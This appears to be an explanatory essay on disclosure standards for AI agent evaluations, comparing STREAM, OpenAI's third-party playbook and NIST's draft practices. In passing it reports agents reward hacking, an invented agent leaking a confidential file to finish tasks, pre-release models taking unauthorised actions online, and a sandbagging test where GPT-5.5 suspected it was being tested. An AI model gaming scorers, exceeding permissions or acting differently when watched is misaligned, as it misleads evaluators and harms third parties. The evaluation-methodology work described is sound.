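# Proposed disclosure standards for the conditions of AI agent evaluations

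## What an agent's score depends on, and what a disclosure standard asks for

An AI *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps, such as opening a file, running a command and using the output to decide what to do next. Developers and outside testers measure agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, which depends on much besides the model. A *disclosure standard* lists the facts that anyone publishing such a score should publish with it, such as the software around the model, how much the agent could spend on each task and how many tries it had. Each item on the list is a *disclosure field*. Researchers, companies and evaluation organisations proposed several such standards in 2025 and 2026, but they disagree about which fields to include.

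### The parts of an agent test

Most of the vocabulary comes from one test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks, each built on a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, edits the code, and passes if the project's unit tests then succeed. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own runs of the benchmark on a page also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, with an unusually full account of the set-up.

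The *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Epoch AI's default scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it has left, then repeats. Its tools run shell commands and edit files. Epoch AI also publishes results from ready-made scaffolds such as Claude Code, a coding agent from the developer Anthropic. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", which causes some confusion because "harness" can also mean the software that hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold the agent harness and the other software the evaluation harness.

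The *sampling budget* is the limit on the tokens, turns, time or money an agent may use on a task. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of uncached input and output, plus 20 million that the model re-reads from a cache, and an agent that exceeds either limit must submit its code as it stands. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task. Testers often make several because model outputs vary from run to run. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of asynchronous work by agents, prescribes three attempts at each of its 200 tasks in each of its test modes. An *excluded task* is one in the published benchmark that the tester did not run or did not count. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines; some need network access, for example.

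A *run record* is the step-by-step log of what an agent did, also called a transcript, trajectory or rollout. For a model served through Anthropic's API, it is the complete list of messages at the end of the run, including every call and response. Run records are the main way to catch *reward hacking*, where an agent gets credit from the scorer without doing the task as intended. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent could in principle copy the human programmers' fix from the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history before each run and blocks network access.

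In tests of security and misuse, *safeguard settings* are the refusal training, filters, classifiers and monitors that were active during the test. A report might list them as "refusal training in place, input classifier off". An *attack set* is the collection of hostile inputs, or the attacking procedure, that testers use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of GPT‑5.5. The institute worked from malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied, and its experts wrote software that carried a successful attack pattern from one query to the next. This is an example of *elicitation*, the work testers put into drawing out a model's best performance or a behaviour they are looking for.

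Developers report most of this in a *system card*, the document they publish with a new model, also called a model card or model report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that, for the system card of its model o3, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test, ProtocolQA, to use open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can understand the change only if the developer documents it well.

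### Why a score belongs to a configuration

Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. OpenAI calls the exact system and conditions behind a result the "configuration". According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the same model can look competent under one scaffold and incompetent under another, because scaffolds differ in what they let the model see and do. An agent that receives a web page as text has to do different work from one that receives a screenshot, even if both are asked to order the same laptop case.

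Readers probably can't correct for each condition by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports that, for the SWE-bench Verified result, OpenAI gave GPT‑5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking of solutions, and that the same prompt did not benefit o3. If a prompt helps one model but not another, no single correction for that prompt will work for both.

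A model's name may also not identify exactly which model was tested. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, note that providers silently point existing names at newer models, and therefore want the date of the run on record. They began their study after finding two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they were still unsure which score to cite. The two testers had used different scaffolds. One was the benchmark's official agent loop, whose version label the maintainers had since changed. Both testers had behaved reasonably, but the published material did not allow a comparison.

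### One agent, three scores

An invented example shows how much honest scores can differ. Suppose an agent solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 tasks on the first attempt. Twenty of the 200 unsolved tasks failed because they would not run on the tester's machines. The tester gives the agent two more attempts at each of the remaining tasks, and by the end it has solved 360 of the 500 at least once.

| What the tester counts | Solved | Tasks counted | Score |
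|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, all tasks | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| First attempt, without the 20 that would not run | 300 | 480 | 62.5% |
| Any success in three attempts, without the same 20 | 360 | 480 | 75% |

All three lines describe the same agent. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know which tasks the tester counted, how many attempts the agent had at each, and how the tester combined those attempts into one result.

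A reader who knows how many tasks were excluded can calculate a range for the score on the full benchmark. If the 20 excluded tasks had run properly, the agent would have solved between none and all of them, so its first-attempt score would be between 60% and 64%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a real case well. It gives a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, states that OpenAI omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on its infrastructure, lists all 23, and adds that the score falls to 52.1% if they count as failures. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can cover different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI records that GPT‑5's score is based on 477 tasks and that of Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. The effect is often tiny. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes from its own runs would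 change one model's score on a related leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The reason for an exclusion matters as much as the number of exclusions, because a tester who can drop tasks after seeing the results can raise any score. *Async-RBench* prohibits this in writing. It allows a rerun under the same configuration after a documented infrastructure fault, but never because of a low score, and it scores an agent that exhausts its budget normally.

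The number of attempts means little without the rule for combining their results. Anthropic explains the two common extremes, *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, which counts it only if all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). In the invented example, pass@3 is 75%, while pass^3 cannot exceed 62.5%, because a task the agent failed on the first attempt cannot count. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can check the output and needs only one good answer out of three, while pass^k may suit a customer-service agent, which has to get it right every time.

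A reader also cannot calculate one measure from the other. If the agent had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would solve roughly 95% of them within three attempts (1 − 0.375³). It reached only 75% because its failures cluster on tasks that it rarely or never solves. This pattern depends on both the agent and the tasks, so it has to be reported.

### Good reporting of a bad test

A disclosure standard governs what the publisher of a score writes down, not the quality of the test. Epoch AI's page, for example, gives the scaffold, the tools, the token limits, the excluded tasks and a dated list of changes for a benchmark that Epoch AI now labels "Flawed". McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply fully with their own standard while the evaluation it describes is highly flawed. Good reporting gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also say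 that a paper with a very low disclosure score may describe careful work whose details its authors left out.

The separation is easy to miss because three related instruments cover similar material. One is the benchmark design checklist. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers one for people who build benchmarks. Such a checklist is meant to prevent defects like one in *Terminal-Bench*, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic describes how a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring code looked in one particular place, so an agent could fail even if its script was correct. Full disclosure of budgets and attempts would not fix that defect. Part of the 2025 checklist does cover reporting, including open data, statistical significance and evidence on how much known defects matter. But it is written for the benchmark's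 makers, and an agent disclosure standard also has to bind whoever runs the benchmark afterwards.

A safety threshold is the level of performance at which a developer concludes that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence against expert-level skill. Their standard requires the developer to state its threshold and whether it set the threshold before or after running the test, but does not prescribe a value.

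An audit goes further than either, because an independent party checks the publisher's statements against the records. A disclosure standard alone relies on those statements being accurate. Writers use the term "audit" loosely, though. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, call their study an audit, but they read papers and code repositories and did not rerun any evaluations.

### Who reports, who reads, and where the idea comes from

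Four kinds of organisation publish agent scores. Developers report them in system cards and launch posts. Third-party evaluators such as Epoch AI and government institutes such as the UK's run their own tests. Benchmark authors keep public leaderboards. Readers want different things from these scores. A company choosing between two agents wants to know whether their scores are comparable. An official looking at a low score on a dangerous task wants to know whether the model is weak, the testers made too little effort, or a safeguard blocked the ability.

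Developers inherited the form of the system card from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, its test data and its performance broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Part of the motive was that commercial face-recognition systems had failed on some groups, and people learned of it only after the systems were in use. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Neither has a scaffold, a token budget or a second attempt, so the format had no fields for recording them.

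Machine-learning conferences also introduced reproducibility checklists, the best known of which is the 2019 NeurIPS checklist. It mostly covers training details, such as random seeds, hardware, and the search for good settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that it covers an agent run in part and that model cards do not cover one at all.

The oldest precursor of these standards is CONSORT, a 1996 guideline for reporting randomised medical trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated it to 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. The paper opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". One checklist item requires researchers to report how many patients were lost or excluded after randomisation, and why. The 20 missing tasks in the invented example are the same sort of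 event. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to measure a trial's quality.

### Three views of what to demand

People who accept Altman's principle for agents still disagree about how to meet it. Some want one fixed list of fields for every result. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for instance, propose a file that software can write automatically at the end of each run, with five fields: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. A fixed list makes omissions visible as empty fields.

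In OpenAI's view, what a report should disclose depends on the claim it makes. A tester who wants to show the most a model can do should use the strongest credible scaffold and budget, and explain why they are credible. A tester who compares two models should test both under the same conditions and report those conditions. A report that makes a claim about safeguards has to describe the attacker the testers had in mind. On this view, a disclosure list that ignores a test's purpose would require too much detail for some tests and too little for others.

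Others doubt that any written summary can contain enough information. They want testers to publish the run records themselves, or to run every agent on common infrastructure so that fewer conditions differ. SWE-bench has a leaderboard where all models use the same small scaffold, with version numbers that match releases of the scaffold's code. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists scaffold and model in separate columns, so that readers don't credit the model for the scaffold's contribution or the reverse.

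## A fixed list of fields for every result

The main argument for using the same list of fields in every report is that readers will notice an omission even if they would never have thought to ask about it. For example, if a report gives an agent's score but not the number of attempts allowed, a reader cannot tell whether the agent had one try at each task or five. If every report has a field for attempts, the reader can see that the number is missing.

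STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, takes the idea further. Several of its fields accept "we did not do this" as an answer. For example, developers who never tested a model under alternative conditions have to say so, because an omission could also mean that they tried several conditions and published the most flattering one.

If two reports follow the same list of questions, an outsider can compare them and count the unanswered ones, even without knowing enough biology or security to judge the tests. STREAM gives credit only for what appears in the system card, because readers should find the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit, for example, for human expert scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the system card.

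A list should also help the people who write the reports. McCaslin and colleagues say that many in-house teams and outside evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, under pressure from a commercial release date. With a list, each of them knows in advance what to write down. An outside firm that built a test can fill in the fields on its construction and leave the rest to the developer. Much of the material is the same for every test, so STREAM's three-page template lets developers describe their usual prompts, budgets and safeguards once. A developer who uses a public scaffold only has to name it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences are enough for many fields. They hope the template will save time, but they report no measurements.

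### How STREAM v1 works

STREAM v1 came out in August 2025. Its eight authors include staff of Stanford University, the research institute GovAI, and METR and SecureBio, which both evaluate AI models. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had drawn up to analyse reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors extended it separately and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies commented on the result.

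Five people also graded two recent system cards with a near-final version of STREAM, and criteria were reworded in response. STREAM doesn't report how often the five graders agreed, even though it asks developers for such a figure when human experts grade a model's answers.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (3 criteria)
- construction and grading of the test (9)
- elicitation (3)
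- model performance (3)
- baselines, meaning the human or other scores that a reader can hold the model's score against (5)
- interpretation of the results (5)

Some of these criteria are alternatives. For example, the criteria for human graders don't apply to a test graded by a model, and the criteria for explaining why there is no human baseline don't apply to a test that has one. Between 19 and 23 criteria therefore apply to a typical test.

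On each criterion, a report earns half a point if it supplies everything in the "minimum" and a whole point if it also supplies all or most of the "full credit" material. Full-credit details normally earn nothing if part of the minimum is missing. The six criteria on elicitation and performance are the most relevant to the conditions of an agent test. An *ablation*, in the last row, is a rerun in which the testers change or remove one part of the set-up.

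| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(i) Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had all its safeguards or a reduced set | If the testers used only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's |
| 3(ii) Active mitigations | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the testers tried to bypass them or used a model with weakened safeguards | How hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try; how far refusals affected the test |
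| 3(iii) Elicitation | How the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, any fine-tuning, and which tools and scaffold it had; for agents, also the environment they ran in | The same in much more detail, with the fine-tuning data, example prompts if possible, the ceilings on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |
| 4(i) Summary statistics | The statistics that best represent performance, such as the mean or the maximum | The figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, and a reason for choosing them |
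| 4(ii) Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its confidence level, or another measure such as the standard error | The number of runs, and uncertainty figures that a reader can read off exactly |
| 4(iii) Ablations | Results under major, safety-relevant variations of the test, or a statement that the testers tried none | Summary statistics for each variation, or an explanation of why there were none |

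Criteria 3(i) and 3(ii) guard against misleadingly low scores. A developer who tests only the version with safeguards may report a low score that no longer holds once someone bypasses them. McCaslin and colleagues would like both versions tested, partly because the version with safeguards can also score higher, as it did in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1.

Criterion 3(iii) is probably the most important of the six for agents, but it wrongly lets a report earn half a point without stating the sampling budget, which is the number of tokens the agent could use. Criterion 2(i) treats excluded tasks similarly. Its minimum is the number of tasks the model faced, and only full credit requires the size of the original test and how the testers chose their subset. A report that met every minimum could therefore omit two of the conditions that make agent scores hard to compare.

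The performance criteria call for more than a single percentage, which can mislead. In STREAM's invented example for 4(i), a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, and for a dangerous ability the best run may matter more. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government's industry department, illustrates 4(ii) with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

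STREAM's example of good reporting for 4(iii) shows a mean score rising from 47.3% to 52.6% with a better scaffold, and then to 63.7%. The last step both raises the resource limit and switches from the average of five runs to the best of five answers, so a reader can't tell which change produced the last 11 points.

Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It leaves out red teaming, in which experts probe a model for harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting their criteria is not enough for either. They mention agents in a few places, and say that a report on an agent test should describe the scaffold and environment, give the number of subtasks and explain what counted as success.

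They also thought it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend STREAM to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. There is little sign of an extension so far. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to recent system cards and still called v1 the current version. The GovAI page where McCaslin and colleagues present the standard covers only the chemical and biological version.

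### Lists written for agents

Before STREAM, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that reports of an agent's accuracy should include what it cost to run, because a developer can often raise a score by letting the agent retry until something works. Readers who see only the score will then credit the agent's design with an improvement that came from spending more.

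The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, has 43 items, of which 10 concern the tasks, 20 the scoring, and 13 what the benchmark's makers should report. The reporting items cover open data, statistical significance and evidence about known flaws. Under these items, the makers should also guard against test answers leaking into training data, state which ability the benchmark measures and why the tasks measure it, and compare the results with suitable baselines.

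The request for baselines is useful because a baseline can give readers reason to doubt what a score measures. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts them as solved if the agent leaves the records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

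The checklist paper graded ten popular benchmarks, with one point for each item, and none met every reporting item. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. Agents would be hard to compare even on a benchmark with a perfect score, because the 13 items don't cover how many attempts an agent had or how much it could spend.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* is about a more unusual result, the claim that an AI system has solved an open problem in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician splits a conjecture into small steps, an agent proves each one, and the proof-checking program Lean confirms the proofs. The result is real, but the model may have contributed less than the claim implies. The paper therefore divides an agent's performance among the Model, the Scaffold and the World (roughly, the workspace and outside knowledge available to the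 agent).

Its reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Judging by these names, a report would state which system ran, what rules it ran under, what resources it used, and what record it left. The paper uses the framework and template to audit public claims of solved problems, and finds that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from the environment's.

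The framework in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (September 2026) uses similar categories, although it addresses how developers should divide their resources. It describes a system by its budgets, mechanisms and information. The budgets include the split between building the system and running it. The mechanisms include the rule used to pick the final answer, which most lists leave out.

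The most general of these lists, also from September 2026, is in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), which reviews research on agents that operate websites, laboratories and robots. The paper treats every result as belonging to a configured system with four parts: the model, the scaffold, the environment, and the person or institution that gave the agent its authority. From this it derives six "objects" that every agent evaluation should report.

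Some systems need extra fields. A report on a team of agents, for instance, should compare the team with a strong single agent on the same total budget, because some apparent gains from teamwork may come from extra computation. A report on a robot should describe its calibration and emergency controls.

### An invented result, line by line

Zhu and Cai's list of six objects is short enough to apply in full to an invented announcement: "Our agent, running on Corvid 2 with a browser and a file editor, completed 72% of 150 tasks from DeskTasks. It had up to 100 steps per task. We report the best of three runs."

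| Object | In the announcement | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact model, sampling settings and reasoning budget | "Corvid 2"; arguably the 100-step limit | The version, the settings, any limit on tokens |
| 2. Scaffold: prompts, context handling, memory, tools, retries, subagents, verifiers | A browser and a file editor | Everything else |
| 3. Environment: resets, network access, credentials, effects on other people or live systems | Nothing | All of it |
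| 4. Separate counts of tasks attempted, technically completed, completed within the rules, and externally verified | 150 attempted, 72% "completed" | What "completed" means, and how often the agent broke a rule |
| 5. Repeated trials, cost, time, human interventions and severity of failures | Three runs, but one score | The other two scores and all the rest |
| 6. An archive of run records and the files the agent produced | Nothing | All of it |

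Filling in the table could change the result a good deal, even though the announcement is not unusually bad and does report a step limit. The reported 72% is 108 of 150 tasks. Suppose that in nine of those 108 the agent reached the right final state by emailing a confidential file to someone outside the company. The score for tasks completed within the rules would then be 99 out of 150, or 66%. Separately, if the two unreported runs scored 65% and 64%, averaging them with the reported 72% would give 67%.

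The need for the third object may become clear only when something goes wrong. Zhu and Cai cite an incident report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Pre-release models, which the testers had deliberately left without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet because the test environments were connected to it, in some cases through a misconfiguration.

A report that fully covered all six objects would still leave gaps. "Best of three runs" may mean the best complete pass through the benchmark, or that the agent got credit for a task if any of its three tries succeeded. Zhu and Cai ask for repeated trials but not for the rule that combines them. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* covers at least the choice of final answer. If DeskTasks has 180 published tasks and the agent attempted only 150, an attentive reader could notice the difference,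 but the report would not have to explain it. STREAM does ask how the testers chose a subset.

Zhu and Cai also don't give a scoring rule or a worked example with their list. One grader might accept "a browser and a file editor" as a description of the scaffold, and another might not. STREAM's two levels leave less room for such disagreement, but they can be harsh. If STREAM applied to DeskTasks, the announcement would get zero for uncertainty because it lacks the minimum, a confidence interval or similar measure. It does give the number of runs, but that counts only toward full credit.

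### Box-ticking, ageing and unequal fields

The usual complaint about checklists is that people learn to fill them in without disclosing much. ISED supports minimum disclosures, including the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest. But it warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming, so it favours keeping reporting templates flexible.

With this problem in mind, McCaslin and colleagues cut fields whose value to outside readers was unclear and replaced vague questions with specific ones. In STREAM, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. It is much harder to give an empty answer to these specific questions. They also tried to keep the need to protect hazardous details from being an excuse for vagueness, by letting developers withhold those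 details if an independent party confirms that it has seen them.

This reply seems convincing for fields that every report must fill in, but weaker for fields that apply only in some circumstances, such as changes to a benchmark's recommended scoring. If a report doesn't mention a change, either there was none or the developer ignored the field. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell which, and that the omission may not affect the grade. Many agent conditions, including dropped tasks and human interventions, also apply only in some circumstances. The obvious fix is to make these fields compulsory and accept "none" as an answer, as STREAM already does for ablations.

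Lists also go out of date quickly. STREAM's sample answer on elicitation cites a limit of 16,384 tokens per response and up to 120 seconds of thinking time as a strength. Epoch AI's limit for a single SWE-bench task is 2 million uncached tokens. The two limits measure different things, which is part of the problem, because readers can learn little from a per-response limit about an agent that may respond hundreds of times. Good practice is also still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on its draft practices for testing language models and agents, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

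McCaslin and colleagues reply that they numbered the standard for this reason. They expect to revise it, and say that v1 may contain errors they will later disown. That is sensible, but every revision makes grades harder to compare with earlier ones, and comparison over time is one of the reasons for having a list. Zhu and Cai's broad headings should last longer, because a future agent will still have a model, a scaffold and an environment, but they give an author much less guidance on what to write.

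The hardest objection to answer is that a list treats all fields alike, though some matter more than others. STREAM gives one point for describing the elicitation in detail and one for stating how long the safety team had to consider the results. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also gives one point per item. If a system card earns 20 points out of 23, the total does not show whether the three missing points were for trivial details or for the whole set-up of the agent.

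McCaslin and colleagues answer that they consider every criterion necessary. In their view, a report that falls short on any of them gives outsiders too little to scrutinise the evaluation, and half points only recognise an honest effort. Their position is consistent but hard to accept for agent evaluations. STREAM also requires a forecast of how the next model will do, and a reader can make good use of an agent's score without one, but may not know what the score means without the token limit. A grader can avoid much of this problem by publishing the grade for each field without a total.

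A field can also matter more in some tests than in others. METR (2026) argues that if an agent's score barely changes as it spends more, the raw score is enough, given a reasonable amount of spending, but if the score keeps climbing, the measure has to account for spending. Dropping the budget field whenever it makes no difference wouldn't work, because a reader can only learn that from results at more than one budget. STREAM's ablation criterion comes close to requiring such results. But it doesn't normally count a change in how the testers sampled the answers, so a second result with more attempts per task would usually earn no credit.

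## Reporting fitted to the claim a result is meant to support

The right token limit for an agent depends on what the tester wants to find out. Suppose three teams test Corvid 2, the invented model from the DeskTasks example, on 40 tasks that each involve breaking into a practice computer network.

- One team wants to know how much damage the model could do in skilled hands. It switches off the safeguards, spends two months fitting a scaffold to the model and allows 50 million tokens per task. The agent completes 26 tasks, or 65%.
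- Another team wants to know whether Corvid 2 is better than a rival model. It runs both in the same simple scaffold with 5 million tokens per task. Corvid 2 completes 14 tasks (35%) and the rival 17 (42.5%).
- The last team wants to know whether the safeguards work. It leaves them on and gives a security expert 40 hours to find a way past them. The agent completes 6 tasks (15%).

All these results could be reported honestly, yet each would mislead a reader who needed one of the others. An official who took 35% as the limit of the model's ability would badly underestimate it. A buyer who compared Corvid 2's 65% with the rival's 42.5% would pick Corvid 2, although it scored lower than the rival under equal conditions. No single test could have answered every question, because a team can't tune a scaffold to one model while keeping it neutral between two, or test safeguards that are switched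 off.

A fixed list of fields would make every team state its token limit, but a reader couldn't judge from that number alone whether 5 million tokens was enough. For a comparison, it may be enough that both models had the same limit. For a claim about the most a model can do, the limit has to be so high that raising it would make little difference. For a safeguard test, it should match what a real attacker could afford. People who want reports to start with the claim therefore argue that the claim determines whether a reported condition is adequate.

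### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, published on 29 May 2026, is the most detailed version of this view for agents. It covers three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up and different evidence for each.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task under strong elicitation | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The scaffold and tools, the elicitation guidance, the budget, the tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
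| One system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, the cost or token efficiency, and known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The behaviour of concern, the safeguard settings, the attack strategy and its scaffold, and the budget or effort |

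OpenAI's tests of GPT‑5.5 show how the first two set-ups can conflict. On long hacking exercises, the model does better if its scaffold uses *compaction*, a way of preserving the important context as a run gets longer. A scaffold without compaction might be acceptable for comparing several models, but the results would understate what GPT‑5.5 can do. If testers compare systems that each run in their own optimised scaffold, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of whole systems, since the difference may not come from the models.

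OpenAI cites METR's estimates of *time horizons* as a good example of a controlled comparison. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small group of scaffolds for all the models in one batch of estimates. When it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the models.

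For claims of maximum ability, OpenAI says the report should call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the highest budget tested. In safeguard tests, a weak attack shows only that the safeguards resist simple prompting, while an attack with an unrealistically large budget can make them look worse than they are.

The playbook closes with six items that OpenAI thinks standards for third-party reports should require when agent abilities matter:

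- the claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates a ceiling or tests safeguards
- the content of the test, in enough detail to show which skills or failures it examines
- the tested system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, and the expected cost per success where that applies
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the tested set-up matches the broader claim
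- validity checks, meaning how the testers looked for anything that could distort the result, and what they did about confirmed cases

The last item covers several ways a score can be misleading. For example, an agent may earn credit through reward hacking, it may have seen the answers in training, or the task may be impossible. METR more than halved its time-horizon estimate for GPT‑5.4 after discounting successes that came from reward hacking. The importance of each problem depends on the claim. If a model refuses 10 of 40 computer-hacking tasks, the refusals make an estimate of its maximum ability unreliable, but in a safeguard test they are part of the result.

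Apollo, an outside evaluator, provided a good example of a validity check when it tested GPT‑5.5 for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. It led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability or block its release. GPT‑5.5 still got almost everything right. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The scores alone would have been too reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently outside one.

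OpenAI emphasizes the claim but ends up with what looks a lot like a fixed list of six items. None of them mentions excluded tasks, confidence intervals or the rule for combining attempts. A tester could cover all six and still publish any of the three scores from the invented example in the first section, which range from 60% to 75%, without telling readers which one it was.

The whole list is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exception is reasonable, since a full account of a successful attack could help criminals. But OpenAI doesn't ask testers to mark what they left out, or to have anyone check their reasons for leaving it out. STREAM handles withheld details better because it requires independent confirmation.

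#### Whom the playbook binds

OpenAI wrote the playbook for the people who test its models. In it, OpenAI promises them guidance on elicitation and, where they need it to assess deception or sandbagging, access to the models' reasoning. METR and Apollo have had this access since GPT‑5. The playbook does not commit OpenAI to reporting the six items in its own system cards, although the reasons it gives apply equally to tests a developer runs itself.

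OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test. It asks them to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, and it suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different developers. Using Codex for OpenAI's models makes sense, because many users will do the same. It is a more doubtful choice for comparisons between developers, since a developer may have designed its scaffold to suit its own models. Anyone can inspect the code, but that won't necessarily show whether a rival's model would have done better in another scaffold. OpenAI's other option, a fixed set of several scaffolds, seems safer.

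The playbook doesn't settle how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. OpenAI says this needs more work, partly because a scaffold that supports longer runs may also change which unwanted behaviours appear.

### NIST's draft practices

The US government's guidance also puts the purpose of a test first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released its draft practices for automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the change as recent in October 2026. The practices are voluntary and are meant for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators, so unlike OpenAI's playbook they apply to a developer's own tests.

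The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to write down the ability they want to measure, how they intend to use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. A set of bug-fixing tasks, for instance, directly measures the ability to fix similar bugs, but is at best a proxy for whether an agent could replace a software engineer.

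For the design of the test, the draft offers principles that evaluators have to balance:

- *Comparability* means that results should support a meaningful comparison between models.
- *External validity* means that the test should resemble the real use that the result is supposed to inform.
- *Cost control* matters because more reasoning and more attempts can raise a score as well as the bill.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation, among the draft's principles. This principle can easily conflict with the others. Two months of work on a scaffold for Corvid 2 would improve the model's performance, but it would also cost a lot and make the result harder to compare with the rival's. If the company's customers would use the model in a plain scaffold, the result would also have less external validity.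 Evaluators can't decide from the principles alone which should take priority, so they need to consider the evaluation's objective.

The Box Commons, which promotes independent credentials for AI agents, says in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST's draft treats an agent's scaffold as one of the test's settings. It also praises the draft's coverage of limits on tokens, time and cost, and of the conditions for stopping an open-ended task. Stopping conditions are easy to overlook. An agent that decides when it has finished may give up after using a tenth of its budget, while one that has to continue until the budget runs out may find and correct its mistake.

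The reporting part of NIST's draft covers statistical uncertainty, the sharing of details and data, and "qualified claims", which should not generalise beyond what the benchmark can support. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests considering results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats the release of run records as an emerging practice. "Consider" is weaker than anything in STREAM, where reports lose points for missing items, so evaluators could follow the draft faithfully and still publish reports of very different depth.

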